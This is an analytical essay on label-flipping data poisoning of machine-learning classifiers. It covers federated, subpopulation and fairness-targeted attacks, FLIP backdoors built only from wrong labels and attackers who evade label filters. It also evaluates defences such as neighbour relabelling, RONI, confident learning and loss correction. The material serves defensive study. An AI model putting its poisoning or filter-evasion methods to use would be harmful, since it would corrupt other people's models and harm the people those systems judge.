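With 40% malicious participants, the model no longer recognised any dogs, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Misclassifying every dog should have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points, so gains in other classes must have offset about 3 of them. Most of the gain probably came from cats, since a model that never predicts "dog" will classify more of the ambiguous cat images correctly. In runs with 10% malicious participants, for which Tolpegin and colleagues report the classes separately, recall fell by 6.1 points for dogs and rose by 3.0 for cats. The combined change for the other eight classes was less than 0.2 points.

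The model stopped recognising dogs even though 60% of the dog labels were still correct, probably because the server averages models instead of counting labels. A malicious participant trains its model on data with no dog labels, and that model can shift the average further away from "dog" than the honest models shift it back.

Attackers can't easily predict which pair of classes will work best. At most attack sizes, relabelling aeroplanes as birds did more damage than relabelling dogs as cats, even though the clean model mistook 200 dogs for cats in testing and only 16 aeroplanes for birds.

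The timing of the attack mattered more. When the malicious participants took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered and usually ended up as good as a clean one. When they joined later, the result depended largely on who took part at the end. Final recall for the attacked class was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST if the last round included at least one malicious participant than if it included none. An attacker might get into the last round by keeping his devices charged and online while other people's phones are in use. The developer shouldn't release the last round's model without testing it on each class.

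*GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) tested four established methods by which servers try to discount suspicious contributions. The tests used network traffic and 50 participants whose data differed. The attackers joined after five clean rounds. When a quarter of the participants were malicious, recall for the attacked class was below 0.3% under all four methods on one dataset and between 53% and 60% on the other.

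On the second dataset, recall for the attacked class under Krum, a method that selects the contribution closest to most of the others, was 86% with 5% malicious participants and 54% with 25%. The overall F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, did not reflect this drop. It was 0.974 with 5% malicious participants and 0.975 with 25%.

Some of the other figures are erratic, so the general pattern is clearer than any single number. On the first dataset, the recall of a method that discards extreme values rose from 15% to 76% when the share of malicious participants rose from 5% to 10%, although more attackers should not improve recall. The text and the table are also inconsistent about which dataset is which.

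Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PoiCGAN*, argue that plain label flips give inconsistent results and make the malicious participants' models look abnormal. Their attack, designed for systems that inspect industrial products, therefore alters images as well as labels. A neural network generates images that resemble one class but carry the label of another, and the attacker stops training this network early enough to keep the attacker's own model inconspicuous. Liu and colleagues report success rates 84% higher on average than earlier attacks, while accuracy on the main task fell by less than 9%. A federated system may therefore face stronger attackers than participants who only change labels, though changing only labels is much easier.

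### Groups that have no label of their own

An attacker can also target part of a class. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on groups of similar examples, such as one cluster of pictures among many. The attacker can't see the developer's training data or the finished model's parameters, but always has a separate dataset of the same kind and, in most of the experiments, knows the type of model.

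The attacker first divides his own data into groups, either by recorded characteristics, such as education, race and gender, or by training a model and using an algorithm to find clusters among the features it computes. He then chooses a group and adds examples of it from his own data to the developer's training set, all with the same wrong label. If he adds as many examples as the training set already has from that group, half of the group's labels in the final set are wrong.

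The results for attacks of that size, averaged over the five clusters that suffered most, were:

| Task | Mislabelled examples added per attack (approximate) | Rise in errors in the group (percentage points) | Rise in errors elsewhere (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects (CIFAR-10) | 181 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Telling men's faces from women's (UTKFace) | 38 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Predicting whether income exceeds $50,000 (UCI Adult) | 45 | 34.3 | 1.4 |
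| Judging film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB) | 136 | 12.9 | 0.5 |

In the worst case for the face classifier, 29 mislabelled pictures in a training set of 7,000 raised the error rate in one cluster by 50 percentage points.

Attacks on clusters did more damage than attacks on groups defined by recorded characteristics. With two mislabelled examples for every genuine one, accuracy fell by 37 points on the five worst-affected clusters in the income data, compared with 20 points on the five worst-affected demographic groups. This makes sense because the clusters are based on features that a similar model uses to tell examples apart, while two people of the same age, race and gender may differ widely in those features.

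Larger models were generally more vulnerable. When Jagielski and colleagues retrained only the last layers of a language model on the film reviews, errors in the five worst clusters rose by 2.9 points, compared with 12.9 points when they retrained the whole model. They suggest that a larger model learns more boundaries that apply only to one group.

These figures describe the attacker's best cases. Jagielski and colleagues attacked many clusters and reported the ones with the most damage on the test data, so an attacker who targets a particular group should expect less damage. An attacker who guesses the wrong type of model also does worse. When the clusters for CIFAR-10 came from a different network, the average damage in the five worst-hit clusters fell from 62 to 16 points.

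Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on automatic defences. They assume that the data consist of $k$ separate groups and that the model decides about each group using only that group's labels. The smallest group then has at most $n/k$ of the $n$ training examples. The attacker can add a copy of each of them with the opposite label, so the learner can only guess, as in Kearns and Li's proof. When the data are more diverse, the smallest group is smaller and the attacker needs to add fewer examples. Real models don't fit these assumptions exactly, and no group in the experiments fell to zero accuracy even when two thirds of its labels were false. The proof also doesn't cover review by people, who can look at the examples and decide which labels are right.

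The attacker in these experiments adds mislabelled examples without changing existing ones. *Fragile Giants* (2024) takes up the same idea and defines a version in which the attacker transforms the training set itself. Flipping existing labels takes fewer changes than adding examples, because each flip adds a wrong label and removes a correct one. In a group of 100 correctly labelled examples, the attacker would have to add 101 mislabelled examples to reverse the majority, but flip only 51 labels.

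### Wider gaps between demographic groups

Jagielski and colleagues included demographic groups among their targets. In the income data, accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%, with two mislabelled examples for every genuine one. In the face data, accuracy fell from 100% to 60% for Latino and Middle Eastern people aged 60 or over, and by about 15 points for white people aged 30 to 45. The 60% figure was probably measured on very few faces, since the fall was exactly 40 points at all three attack sizes.

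The face classifier received only pixels, not anyone's race or age. Leaving protected characteristics out of the data therefore does not protect a group from this attack, because the model can infer them from the other features.

*Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes an attack meant mainly to widen such a gap. The attacker trains a surrogate model and uses it to craft examples that increase the disparity against a protected group while keeping overall performance acceptable. These examples are added to the training set, so the attack does not rely only on flipped labels. It may go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness for the targeted group. For example, a developer who compares men with women might miss an attack on older women.

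Biased officials can have the same effect without any attack. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested the effect of changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, as happens when an office wrongly refuses people who qualify. The study measured equal opportunity, which compares recall (the share of qualified people the model correctly identifies) between groups. Flipped labels affected this measure much more than having too few examples from the group did, and even a small amount of label bias could matter. Recall fell especially for the disadvantaged group.

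This is class-dependent noise confined to one group. Suppose an office wrongly refused 20% of the qualified applicants from that group and decided all other cases correctly. By the earlier formula, a flexible model that can recognise the group will approve its members only if their true chance of being qualified is above 62.5%, compared with 50% for everyone else.

The difference barely changes the overall figures. If the group makes up 10% of applicants and half of its members qualify, those qualified members are 5% of the test data. A fall in the model's recall for them from 90% to 60% would lower its overall accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. AESIA's public-aid system could inherit such a bias from the past decisions it learns from.

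### A backdoor made only of wrong labels

In a typical backdoor attack, some training images carry the trigger, so researchers regarded models trained on clean images as safe from backdoors. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that an attacker can install a backdoor by changing only the training labels. They considered labels from crowds of paid annotators and from distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one.

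The FLIP method uses the path a model follows in training, which is a long series of small changes to its parameters. The attacker trains his own models on a conventionally backdoored copy of the data and records their paths. He then searches for labels that would lead a new model along a similar path if it trained on the original, clean images. The search gives each possible label for an image a score, and he flips the labels of the images where a wrong label has the largest lead over the correct one.

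A model trained on the clean images with the altered labels learns to react to a trigger that appears in none of the training images. With 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10 flipped, the attack succeeded on 99.4% of images that carried the trigger, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.8 percentage points.

The limit on accuracy helps even less here than with a rare class, because an ordinary test set contains no images with the trigger. The 1.8-point loss is a side effect of the wrong labels and would be the same if the backdoor never worked.

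In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) repeated the attack by flipping 1,500 of 50,000 labels (3%). Their main trigger was a faint wave pattern over almost the whole picture. The model classified 99.7% of trucks with this trigger as deer, close to the 99.8% that Jha and colleagues had published. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. The attack also worked for three other pairs of classes, with success rates between 94% and 99%. A small part of that success is ordinary confusion, since even a model trained on clean labels classified 6% of dogs with the trigger as cats.

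With a second trigger, a small high-contrast patch, the attack succeeded 32.4% of the time, compared with a published 99.9%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Dey and Islam put the patch in one corner of the image, while the published figure is for patches in all four corners. They treat their result as incomplete and draw no conclusions from it about defences.

An attacker who has to walk past a camera can't easily lay a faint wave pattern over the whole image, but he could wear a badge or a pair of glasses, which is closer to the single patch. He would also need the training images and enough computing power to train models on them. A labelling contractor could have both, but an employee who can only edit names probably has neither. Dey and Islam also compare several ways of finding the flipped labels, and some of these remove most or all of the attack's effect.

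In the replication, 1,297 of the 1,500 flips fell on pictures of trucks, although FLIP does not require the flips to fall in one class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of trucks, so 26% of them were mislabelled, the same share as in Dahme's sound recordings of trucks. Overall accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Trucks are a tenth of the test data, so even if they accounted for the whole loss, their recall fell by only about 31 points, and the model still recognised most of them when the trigger was absent. The two cases are not equivalent, because the network had some 3,700 correctly labelled trucks left, compared with about 134 in Dahme's study, but the replication shows that flipping a quarter of a class's labels does not always stop a model from recognising that class.

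### Two employees with swapped names

Suppose that in the attendance system with 500 employees and 20 training photographs of each, Marta works 160 hours a month and Luis works 80. Somebody swaps the names on all 40 of their photographs, which is 0.4% of the labels. If the model predicts names directly, it logs each of them as the other, so Marta's record shows 80 hours and Luis's shows 160.

If all employees pass the cameras equally often, the system's accuracy falls by at most 0.4 points, say from 99% to 98.6%. If the same person also swapped the names in the test data, the measured accuracy stays at 99%. The company's total hours don't change either, because the two employees' hours still add up to 240. Marta will probably notice when she is paid for half her hours, but she will have to dispute the log, which is the employer's evidence.

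A one-way flip is easier to detect than a complete swap. If Marta's photographs carry Luis's name and his own photographs are unchanged, the system logs Luis entering twice on days when both come to work. A simple rule that nobody can enter twice without leaving would flag this. After a complete swap, the system logs each person entering once and leaving once, so the rule would miss the swap even though it involves twice as many flips.

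Whether the swap works depends on how the system gets its names. The system in AESIA's example compares each face with identities registered earlier. There, training may teach the network only which features distinguish one face from another, while the names come from the register. If so, a complete swap in the training set has no effect, because all the photographs under each name still show a single person.

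In this design, swapping the names on half of the 40 photographs can do harm, although swapping them on all 40 does none. If ten pictures of Marta carry Luis's name and ten pictures of Luis carry hers, each name covers two faces, and training pushes the network to treat Marta and Luis as one person. It may then confuse them at the door even though the register is correct.

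## Finding and correcting flipped labels

The remedy AESIA names for label flipping is a method by Paudice and colleagues that compares each label with the labels of the most similar examples and changes it if they disagree. For example, if somebody puts Luis's name on a photograph of Marta, the method can correct it because the photograph still looks like her other photographs, which carry her name.

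### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

The developer chooses a number of neighbours, $k$, and an agreement threshold, $\eta$, between 0.5 and 1. For each training example $i$, the algorithm finds the $k$ other examples with the closest features, a set written $N_k(i)$. It then takes the most common label among them, $m_i$, and gives that label to the example if

$$\frac{\text{number of examples in } N_k(i) \text{ with label } m_i}{k}\;\ge\;\eta$$

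The example's own label has no vote. The developer can run the algorithm once or repeat it until no label changes.

The ten emails from the first section show how this works, with $k=4$ and $\eta=0.75$. If an attacker changes the email at 1 to "spam", its nearest neighbours are the emails at 2, 3, 4 and 5. All four are legitimate, so the algorithm restores the correct label. If the attacker changes the email at 5 instead, two of its neighbours are legitimate (3 and 4) and two are spam (6 and 7). Neither label reaches 75%, so the algorithm leaves the wrong label in place.

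| Emails flipped to "spam" | What the algorithm changes | Wrong labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restores 1 | None |
| 5 | Nothing | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | Restores both | None |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Changes 4 and 5 to "spam" | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 |

Flipping the labels at 1 and 2 did more damage to the least-squares classifier than any other pair of flips, and the algorithm corrects both. If the label at 3 is flipped as well, the emails at 1, 2 and 3 support each other's wrong labels, and the emails at 4 and 5 each have three neighbours labelled "spam". The algorithm then corrects none of the flips and wrongly relabels the emails at 4 and 5, so all ten emails end up labelled "spam".

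With only two classes, a threshold of 0.5 has no effect, because one label always has at least half the votes. The algorithm then replaces each point's label with the majority label of its neighbours. Paudice and colleagues used this setting in their main experiment, so their final classifier learned from the output of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which used the recorded labels only as votes.

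With 20% of the training labels flipped, relabelling kept the error rates for breast cancer and spam close to those without an attack, and the error rate for handwritten digits was only slightly higher. When there was no attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels. On the breast cancer data, a large $k$ worked better when many labels were flipped, and a small $k$ worked better when few were. A higher threshold gave less protection because fewer labels were changed.

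Paudice and colleagues chose $k$ using 100 validation examples that the attacker could not alter. The training set also had 100 examples, so the developer needed one trusted label for every untrusted one. AESIA advises using the method when the labels are unreliable and there is no alternative, but a developer with 100 trusted labels could train on those and drop the unsecured source. The experiment did not include a classifier trained this way for comparison.

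In a larger system, the trusted set could be a much smaller share of the data, because it is only used to help choose $k$. Paudice and colleagues think many developers could check a small set by hand before deployment. However, Nowroozi, Jadalla and colleagues (2024) object in *Mitigating Label Flipping Attacks in Malicious URL Detectors Using Ensemble Trees* that the method assumes many benign samples and may reduce accuracy.

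### Errors near the boundary

The method works best on flips far from the decision boundary, where all the neighbours should have the same label. Attackers may instead flip the examples nearest the boundary or pick examples at random, and Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020) included both kinds of attack when they tested a different defence in *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. These attacks usually do less damage to overall accuracy, so missing some of the flips may be tolerable if accuracy is the only concern.

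Nearest-neighbour relabelling is weakest near the decision boundary. This matters especially for the honest mistakes that AESIA wants providers to consider, because people mislabel ambiguous cases more often than clear ones, and ambiguous cases tend to lie near the boundary.

The method also assumes that correctly labelled examples of the same class lie close together. Where two classes overlap, it changes correct labels as well as wrong ones. Paudice and colleagues expect this to affect both classes about equally and so do little harm. That is plausible for their datasets, in which the smaller class made up between 37% and 48% of the examples. If only 2% of insurance claims are fraudulent, most fraudulent claims in an overlapping region will have mainly honest claims as neighbours, so the algorithm will relabel those frauds as honest.

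Relabelling by majority vote among neighbours also distorts probabilities. Suppose 30% of applicants with a certain profile qualify for a benefit, and the recorded features don't show which ones. With $k=9$, most of an applicant's neighbours have "yes" labels only about 10% of the time, so a model trained on the relabelled data would predict a 10% chance for this group instead of 30%. If the office only needs a yes or no, the answer is "no" either way, but a caseworker who relies on the percentage would be misled.

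### Small groups with unusual labels

Suppose five applicants have incomes above the limit for public aid but correctly received it under an exception for carers, and everyone else with similar data was refused. With $k=10$, each of the five has at most four neighbours labelled "grant" and at least six labelled "refuse". So at a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm relabels all five, even if the features separate the carers perfectly.

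Larger groups are also at risk if the feature that distinguishes them has little effect on the distance. For example, a yes-or-no entry for carers may affect the distance far less than an income in euros. Developers can put all features on a common scale, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

A small group with unusual but correct labels can look exactly like a small group under attack. In the earlier example, an attacker flipped 200 of the 300 labels in one group. If the flips are spread randomly within the group and each person's nine nearest neighbours belong to it, most of those neighbours will have the wrong label about 86% of the time. One round of relabelling people to match the majority of their neighbours would then raise the group's share of wrong labels from 67% to about 86%.

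Label errors can harm minority groups more than majority groups. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023), the same level of label error changed calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, 1.5 times as much on average for the minority group as for the majority group. According to the study, real errors may be less harmful than the artificial label flips it used. *AQuA* (2023), a benchmark for methods that detect label errors, also warns that these methods might perpetuate existing biases.

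*Fair-OBNC* (2024) builds fairness into label correction. In tests on fraud data with artificial label noise, it restored the original labels better and came closer to demographic parity (equal rates of positive labels across groups) than the other label-correction methods compared. Equal rates are a sensible target if the difference between groups comes from biased labelling, but if the true rates differ, aiming for equal rates can change correct labels.

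A simpler precaution is to count how many labels the algorithm changes in each group. If it relabels 2% of all applicants but 30% of carers, somebody should look at the carers' files before training. This requires the developer to know which groups to count, and they may not think to check a group defined by an unusual combination of features.

### Testing each example's effect on the model

Label-cleaning methods do not all compare neighbours. *Data Cleaning and Machine Learning* (2023), a review of the field, also describes methods that use a model's confidence, its loss or an example's effect on performance. AESIA recommends one that measures the effect on performance, called reject on negative impact, or RONI. The developer trains the model with and without an example and compares the accuracy on separate validation data:

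$$\Delta_i=\text{accuracy with example } i-\text{accuracy without it}$$

If $\Delta_i$ is too far below zero, the developer leaves the example out. In the email example, the least-squares classifier misclassifies one of ten clean validation emails when trained with the mislabeled email at 1. Without that email, the boundary moves to 5.67 and the classifier makes no mistakes. The mislabeled email therefore lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, so RONI rejects it.

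Testing each training example by retraining the model takes more computation as the dataset grows, as Paudice and colleagues point out. In a recent experiment by Dey and Islam, training an image network on 50,000 pictures took about 56 minutes. Retraining that network to test each picture would take more than five years on the same machine. Faster methods estimate an example's influence without retraining.

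Measuring the effect of removing one photograph at a time can miss a group of flipped labels, however fast the measurement is. If 15 of Marta's 20 photographs are labeled with Luis's name, removing one of them still leaves 14 wrong labels and five correct ones. The model may make the same predictions as before, so each of the 15 photographs can have a measured effect of zero.

RONI's result also depends on the validation data. If the same supplier mislabelled the same group in both the training and validation sets, flipped examples will appear to improve accuracy and correct ones will appear to reduce it. If the validation set has correct labels but contains nobody from the affected group, RONI will find no effect.

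For targeted attacks, AESIA mentions a variant called tRONI, which measures an example's effect on one prediction. It requires a known mistake. If Marta complains that the system logs her as Luis, the developer can look for the training photographs that push the model towards that answer. This makes tRONI more useful for investigating a complaint than for screening data in advance.

### Confident learning

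A developer who cannot train a model thousands of times can use a model's predicted probabilities to look for wrong labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed one such method in *Confident Learning*, and the software package Cleanlab implements it. The developer usually splits the data into parts and predicts the labels of each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model makes predictions for examples it was trained on.

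Some classes are harder to recognise than others, so the method sets a separate threshold for each. The threshold for class $j$ is the average probability that the model gives to $j$ for the examples labelled $j$:

$$t_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,\tilde y_i=j}\hat p_j(x_i)$$

Suppose the average, which serves as the threshold, is 0.8 for photographs labelled "Marta" and 0.7 for those labelled "Luis". A photograph labelled "Marta" gets a probability of 0.75 for Luis and 0.25 for Marta. It exceeds Luis's threshold but not Marta's, so the method counts it as a photograph of Luis mislabelled "Marta". If the probabilities were 0.6 for Luis and 0.4 for Marta, it would exceed neither threshold and the method would not count it. If an example exceeds several thresholds, the method picks whichever of those classes has the highest probability.

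The resulting table of counts, called the confident joint, estimates how many examples have each combination of recorded and true label. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) describes the remaining steps, in which the developer removes the examples suspected of being mislabeled, reweights the classes to compensate and retrains the model.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, which is no longer true when an attacker concentrates flips on one group. In the group of 300 with 200 flipped labels, the other parts of the data contain the same kind of error, so models trained on them can learn to predict "no" with confidence, which makes the 100 correct labels look like the mistakes.

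The method also needs each example to have a single correct class, a requirement that *Data quality dimensions for fair AI* (2023) criticises. The photograph of two employees side by side does not meet this requirement. If the model is confident about the employee whose name is missing from the label, the method would report a defensible label as an error.

### STRIP and outlier filters

AESIA also recommends STRIP, a method that Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, designed to find backdoor triggers. When an image arrives, the system makes many copies and lays a different picture over each. It then measures how much the model's predictions vary, using their entropy:

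$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of copies that the model assigns to class $c$. If the model gives four different names equally often for copies of an ordinary photograph of Marta blended with other pictures, the entropy is 2 bits. If the photograph contains a trigger strong enough to override everything else, the model gives the attacker's chosen name every time and the entropy is zero, so low entropy is a warning sign of a trigger.

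STRIP can't detect plain label flips because they don't add a trigger. When the model misidentifies Marta as Luis, its prediction depends on her face, so blending her photograph with other pictures changes the predictions as it would for anyone else's photograph.

The timing in the attendance example is also odd, because the design team uses STRIP during training, while Gao and colleagues built it to test images arriving at a working system. If a backdoor is made only of wrong labels, the training images are clean and the trigger appears only at the door, so STRIP might catch the attack there but could not catch it by checking the training images.

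Several of the agency's other suggestions, such as Z-score and Isolation Forest, are general outlier filters. They look for examples with unusual features, but flipping a label doesn't change the features. If the developer filters the photographs under each name separately, a single picture of Marta among Luis's may stand out, but ten may form a group dense enough to pass.

### Features that wrong labels have distorted

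Nearest-neighbour methods depend on how the developer measures similarity. For images, this usually means comparing features from a neural network, and a network trained on the flipped labels may produce misleading features. Dey and Islam tested this on FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes only labels, with 1,500 wrong labels among the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. They scored how suspicious each image was by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had a different label, and changed only the features between tests.

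They compared the results by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped image has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every flipped image ranks above every correctly labelled one.

In the attack that made the model classify dogs as cats, the neighbour test scored 0.546 with features from a network trained on the flipped labels and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels. To fit the wrong labels, the poisoned network had learned features that placed the mislabelled dogs among the cats, so their labels matched those of their neighbours.

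The smaller network scored 0.995 when trained on correct labels, so its poor result came from the wrong labels rather than from the network itself. A developer cannot use the correctly trained version as a defence, since anyone with the correct labels would not need to search for flips.

Computing the DINOv2 features took about 8% as long as training the model once. Methods that search the features of a poisoned model roughly double the training time, because the developer must train that model first and then train another on the cleaned data.

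The advantage may not carry over to other kinds of data. Dey and Islam point out that DINOv2's features already separate the CIFAR-10 classes so well that a nearest-neighbour classifier using them is right 96.3% of the time. They did not test medical scans or industrial images, where similar examples may not lie so close together. The developer of the public-aid system could measure distances using recorded facts, such as income and household size. The labels have not distorted these facts, but they may not separate the classes nearly as well as DINOv2's features separate CIFAR-10.

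### Detection scores and safer models

Dey and Islam then deleted the most suspicious images and retrained the model. Besides the neighbour test, they tried a method that compares each image with the average features of every class. The averages are based on the recorded labels, so flipped images distort them. To reduce this distortion, the method recalculates each average without the 20% of images farthest from it.

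The table shows the results for dogs classified as cats and trucks classified as deer. Attack success is how often the retrained model assigns images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. The last three methods used DINOv2 features and deleted the same number of images. SPECTRE, an established defence against backdoors, searches the features of the poisoned model.

| Method | Images deleted (dogs / trucks) | AUROC (dogs) | Attack success, dogs | Attack success, trucks |
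|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | – | 94.7% | 99.7% |
| SPECTRE | 10,000 / 10,000 | – | 51.3% | 1.0% |
| Confident learning | 2,728 / 2,981 | 0.959 | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| Neighbour test | 2,728 / 2,981 | 0.967 | 53.6% | 8.6% |
| Class averages | 2,728 / 2,981 | 0.951 | 25.7% | 0.2% |

On the dog images, the class-average method had the lowest AUROC but produced the safest model. AUROC measures the whole ranking, including tens of thousands of images that no developer would delete. Only the top 5% or 6% of the ranking matters here, and the class-average method put many more flipped labels there. A developer who chose by AUROC alone would have picked the neighbour test, which left the attack twice as successful.

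Some smaller differences in the study are less convincing. A variant of the neighbour test had better detection scores but left attack success about three percentage points higher. That increase could be chance, because attack success after the class-average method varied by about as much between training runs.

Dey and Islam deleted suspicious images rather than relabelling them, so their experiment does not directly test the Spanish remedy. Their figures can still be used to estimate what relabelling might do. On the dog images, flagging every image whose label differs from those of more than half its neighbours gives 2,728 images, of which about 1,016 are flipped and 1,712 are not. If the developer changed the labels on all of them and corrected every flipped one, the 1,712 correct labels would become wrong. Together with the 484 flips that the test missed, the file would then contain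 about 2,200 wrong labels, compared with 1,500 before. The new errors might do less harm, since nobody chose them to install a backdoor.

Dogs and cats were harder to protect than trucks and deer because some dogs look like cats. Dey and Islam counted 265 dog pictures that an attacker could relabel as cats without most of the neighbouring pictures having a different label. They found no truck pictures that could be relabelled as deer in this way. In two other attacks, between cars and trucks and between cats and dogs, the counts were 72 and 82, and about a quarter of the attack again survived. An attendance system would probably have the same problem with two siblings on the staff.

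A small trusted set of 1,000 verified images helped to choose the threshold for flagging a label. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the neighbour test caught 82% of the flipped labels among the dogs, compared with 68% under the simple majority rule. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the test caught only 39%.

### Attackers who know the filter

Dey and Islam also simulated an attacker who knows which method the developer uses, has the same features and scoring program, and flips only labels that will not look suspicious. The class-average method, the best in the table, found just 1.4% of the flips designed to evade it, while the neighbour test found 58.5% of the same flips. The neighbour test is cruder but harder to evade. Under the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could place 579 flips against the class-average method but only five against the neighbour test.

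The attacker had not prepared for the neighbour test, but using it did not clearly produce a safer model. When each method deleted 5% of the data, the neighbour test removed 45% of the flipped labels and the class-average method removed 28%. After retraining, the attack succeeded 22.2% of the time with the neighbour test and 24.2% with the class-average method, a difference too small to distinguish from chance over three runs.

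Dey and Islam conclude that deletion reaches a ceiling, beyond which removing more flips no longer reduces the attack's success. The evidence fits a plateau better, because removing every flip would presumably lower the success rate to about 6%, the rate for a model trained on correct labels. Still, a developer who catches half the flips instead of a quarter may gain very little.

Evading the filter also weakened the attack. Without deletion, these stealthy attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time, and deletion lowered that rate by only four or five points. The attacker who ignored the filter succeeded 94.7% of the time when nobody used one. A filter can therefore weaken an attack by limiting which labels the attacker can flip, even if it finds few of the flips. The filter might weaken a stronger attacker less, because the simulated one chose which images to flip but did not redesign the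 labels to suit the restriction.

Earlier work found similar weaknesses in filters against other kinds of poisoning. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks built to pass five common filters, each of which deleted the most unusual 5% of every class. Adding 3% poisoned examples raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. Older attacks that did not account for the filters failed against them.

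One of their techniques was to place poisoned examples close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) also criticises filters that assume poisoned examples lie far from clean ones. The error rates in Koh and colleagues' study do not apply to label flipping, because the attackers could design new examples and the nearest-neighbour filter measured distance without comparing labels. Clustering can still help hide flipped labels, as the three flipped emails at 1, 2 and 3 show, but an attacker who can only change labels has to find a suitable cluster among the existing examples.

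### Reviewing suspicious labels

Since all of these methods also flag correct labels, it is safer to have people review the labels they flag. AESIA similarly asks providers to diagnose outliers thoroughly before deleting anything. Review is practical for photographs, where a person can often see that the label is wrong. Weerasinghe and colleagues note that it is not feasible for some communications data, which cannot be converted into a form that people can readily interpret.

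Checking only the images that the neighbour test flags can save reviewers a great deal of work. In the dog experiment, more than a third of the flagged images (about 1,016) had flipped labels, while a random selection of the same size would contain only about 82. Reviewers could keep the labels of images that the test flagged by mistake, but they would still miss the flips that it did not flag.

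## Training that tolerates wrong labels, and what can be proved

Filters and reviewers miss some wrong labels, so a developer also needs a training method that tolerates the rest. Some methods assume the errors follow a known random pattern, while others assume an adversary who places a limited number of flips where they do the most damage. A few of the latter provide a certificate, a proof that a given prediction stays the same under up to a stated number of label flips.

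### Loss correction

Loss correction is for class-dependent noise, where the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label. Natarajan and colleagues proposed it for two classes in 2013, and Patrini and colleagues extended it to more classes in 2017. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) lists both versions among the successful methods for random label noise.

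Suppose an office that decides on public aid wrongly refused 30% of the applicants who qualified and wrongly approved 10% of those who did not. Its table of error rates is:

| True answer | Recorded as "yes" | Recorded as "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifies | 70% | 30% |
| Does not qualify | 10% | 90% |

If 60% of applicants with a certain profile qualify, but the data records a "yes" for only 70% of those who qualify and for 10% of those who don't, the share with a recorded "yes" is $0.7\times0.6+0.1\times0.4$, or 46%. An ordinary model trained on these labels learns that 46%, which is below half, so it predicts "no".

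One form of loss correction passes the model's prediction through the table before comparing it with the records. A prediction of 60% becomes 46%, which fits the records better than any other figure. Training therefore leads the model to predict 60%, which gives the output "yes". The developer leaves the table out once the system is in use.

The method of Natarajan and colleagues changes the penalties instead. Let $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$ be the penalties that a prediction would receive if the right answer were "yes" or "no". As before, $r_1$ is the share of true yeses recorded as "no", and $r_0$ the share of true noes recorded as "yes". The corrected penalties for a recorded "yes" and a recorded "no" are

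$$\tilde\ell_{\text{yes}}=\frac{(1-r_0)\,\ell_{\text{yes}}-r_1\,\ell_{\text{no}}}{1-r_0-r_1}\qquad\qquad \tilde\ell_{\text{no}}=\frac{(1-r_1)\,\ell_{\text{no}}-r_0\,\ell_{\text{yes}}}{1-r_0-r_1}$$

With the office's error rates, the two penalties are $1.5\,\ell_{\text{yes}}-0.5\,\ell_{\text{no}}$ and about $1.17\,\ell_{\text{no}}-0.17\,\ell_{\text{yes}}$. An applicant who qualifies has a 70% chance of the first penalty and a 30% chance of the second, so the expected penalty is exactly $\ell_{\text{yes}}$. The errors cancel out over many records, although the penalty on a single record can be far off. If $r_0+r_1$ is close to 1, the labels contain almost no information, the denominator is close to zero, and the method needs a very large amount of data.

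### Error rates from a trusted set

The developer rarely knows the error rates, but can estimate them from a small trusted set. Suppose a caseworker decides 500 randomly chosen cases again from the original files. If 200 of the applicants qualified and the office had refused 60 of them, the estimate of $r_1$ is 30%, plus or minus about 6 points. For the profile with 46% recorded yeses, the corrected figure could then range from about 54% to 67%. The answer is "yes" throughout that range, but a caseworker who relies on the percentage should know how uncertain it is.

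The table gives error rates for each true answer, so the caseworker can't fill it in by reviewing refusals alone. That review would show the share of refusals that were wrong, but the table records the share of qualified people whom the office refused.

Rare classes need a larger trusted set. If 2% of insurance claims are fraudulent, a random sample of 500 contains about ten frauds. If three of them were labelled "honest", the true error rate among frauds could be from about 7% to 65%.

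### When the errors depend on the input

A single table also hides differences between groups. Suppose the office refused 60% of qualified carers but only about 27% of other qualified applicants. If carers make up a tenth of those who qualify, the average is still 30%. Suppose also that 60% of applicants with a given profile truly qualify, whether or not they are carers. The share of recorded yeses is 28% for carers, which the table corrects to only 30%, and 48% for everyone else, which it corrects to 63%. The model still refuses the carers and slightly overestimates how many of the others qualify.

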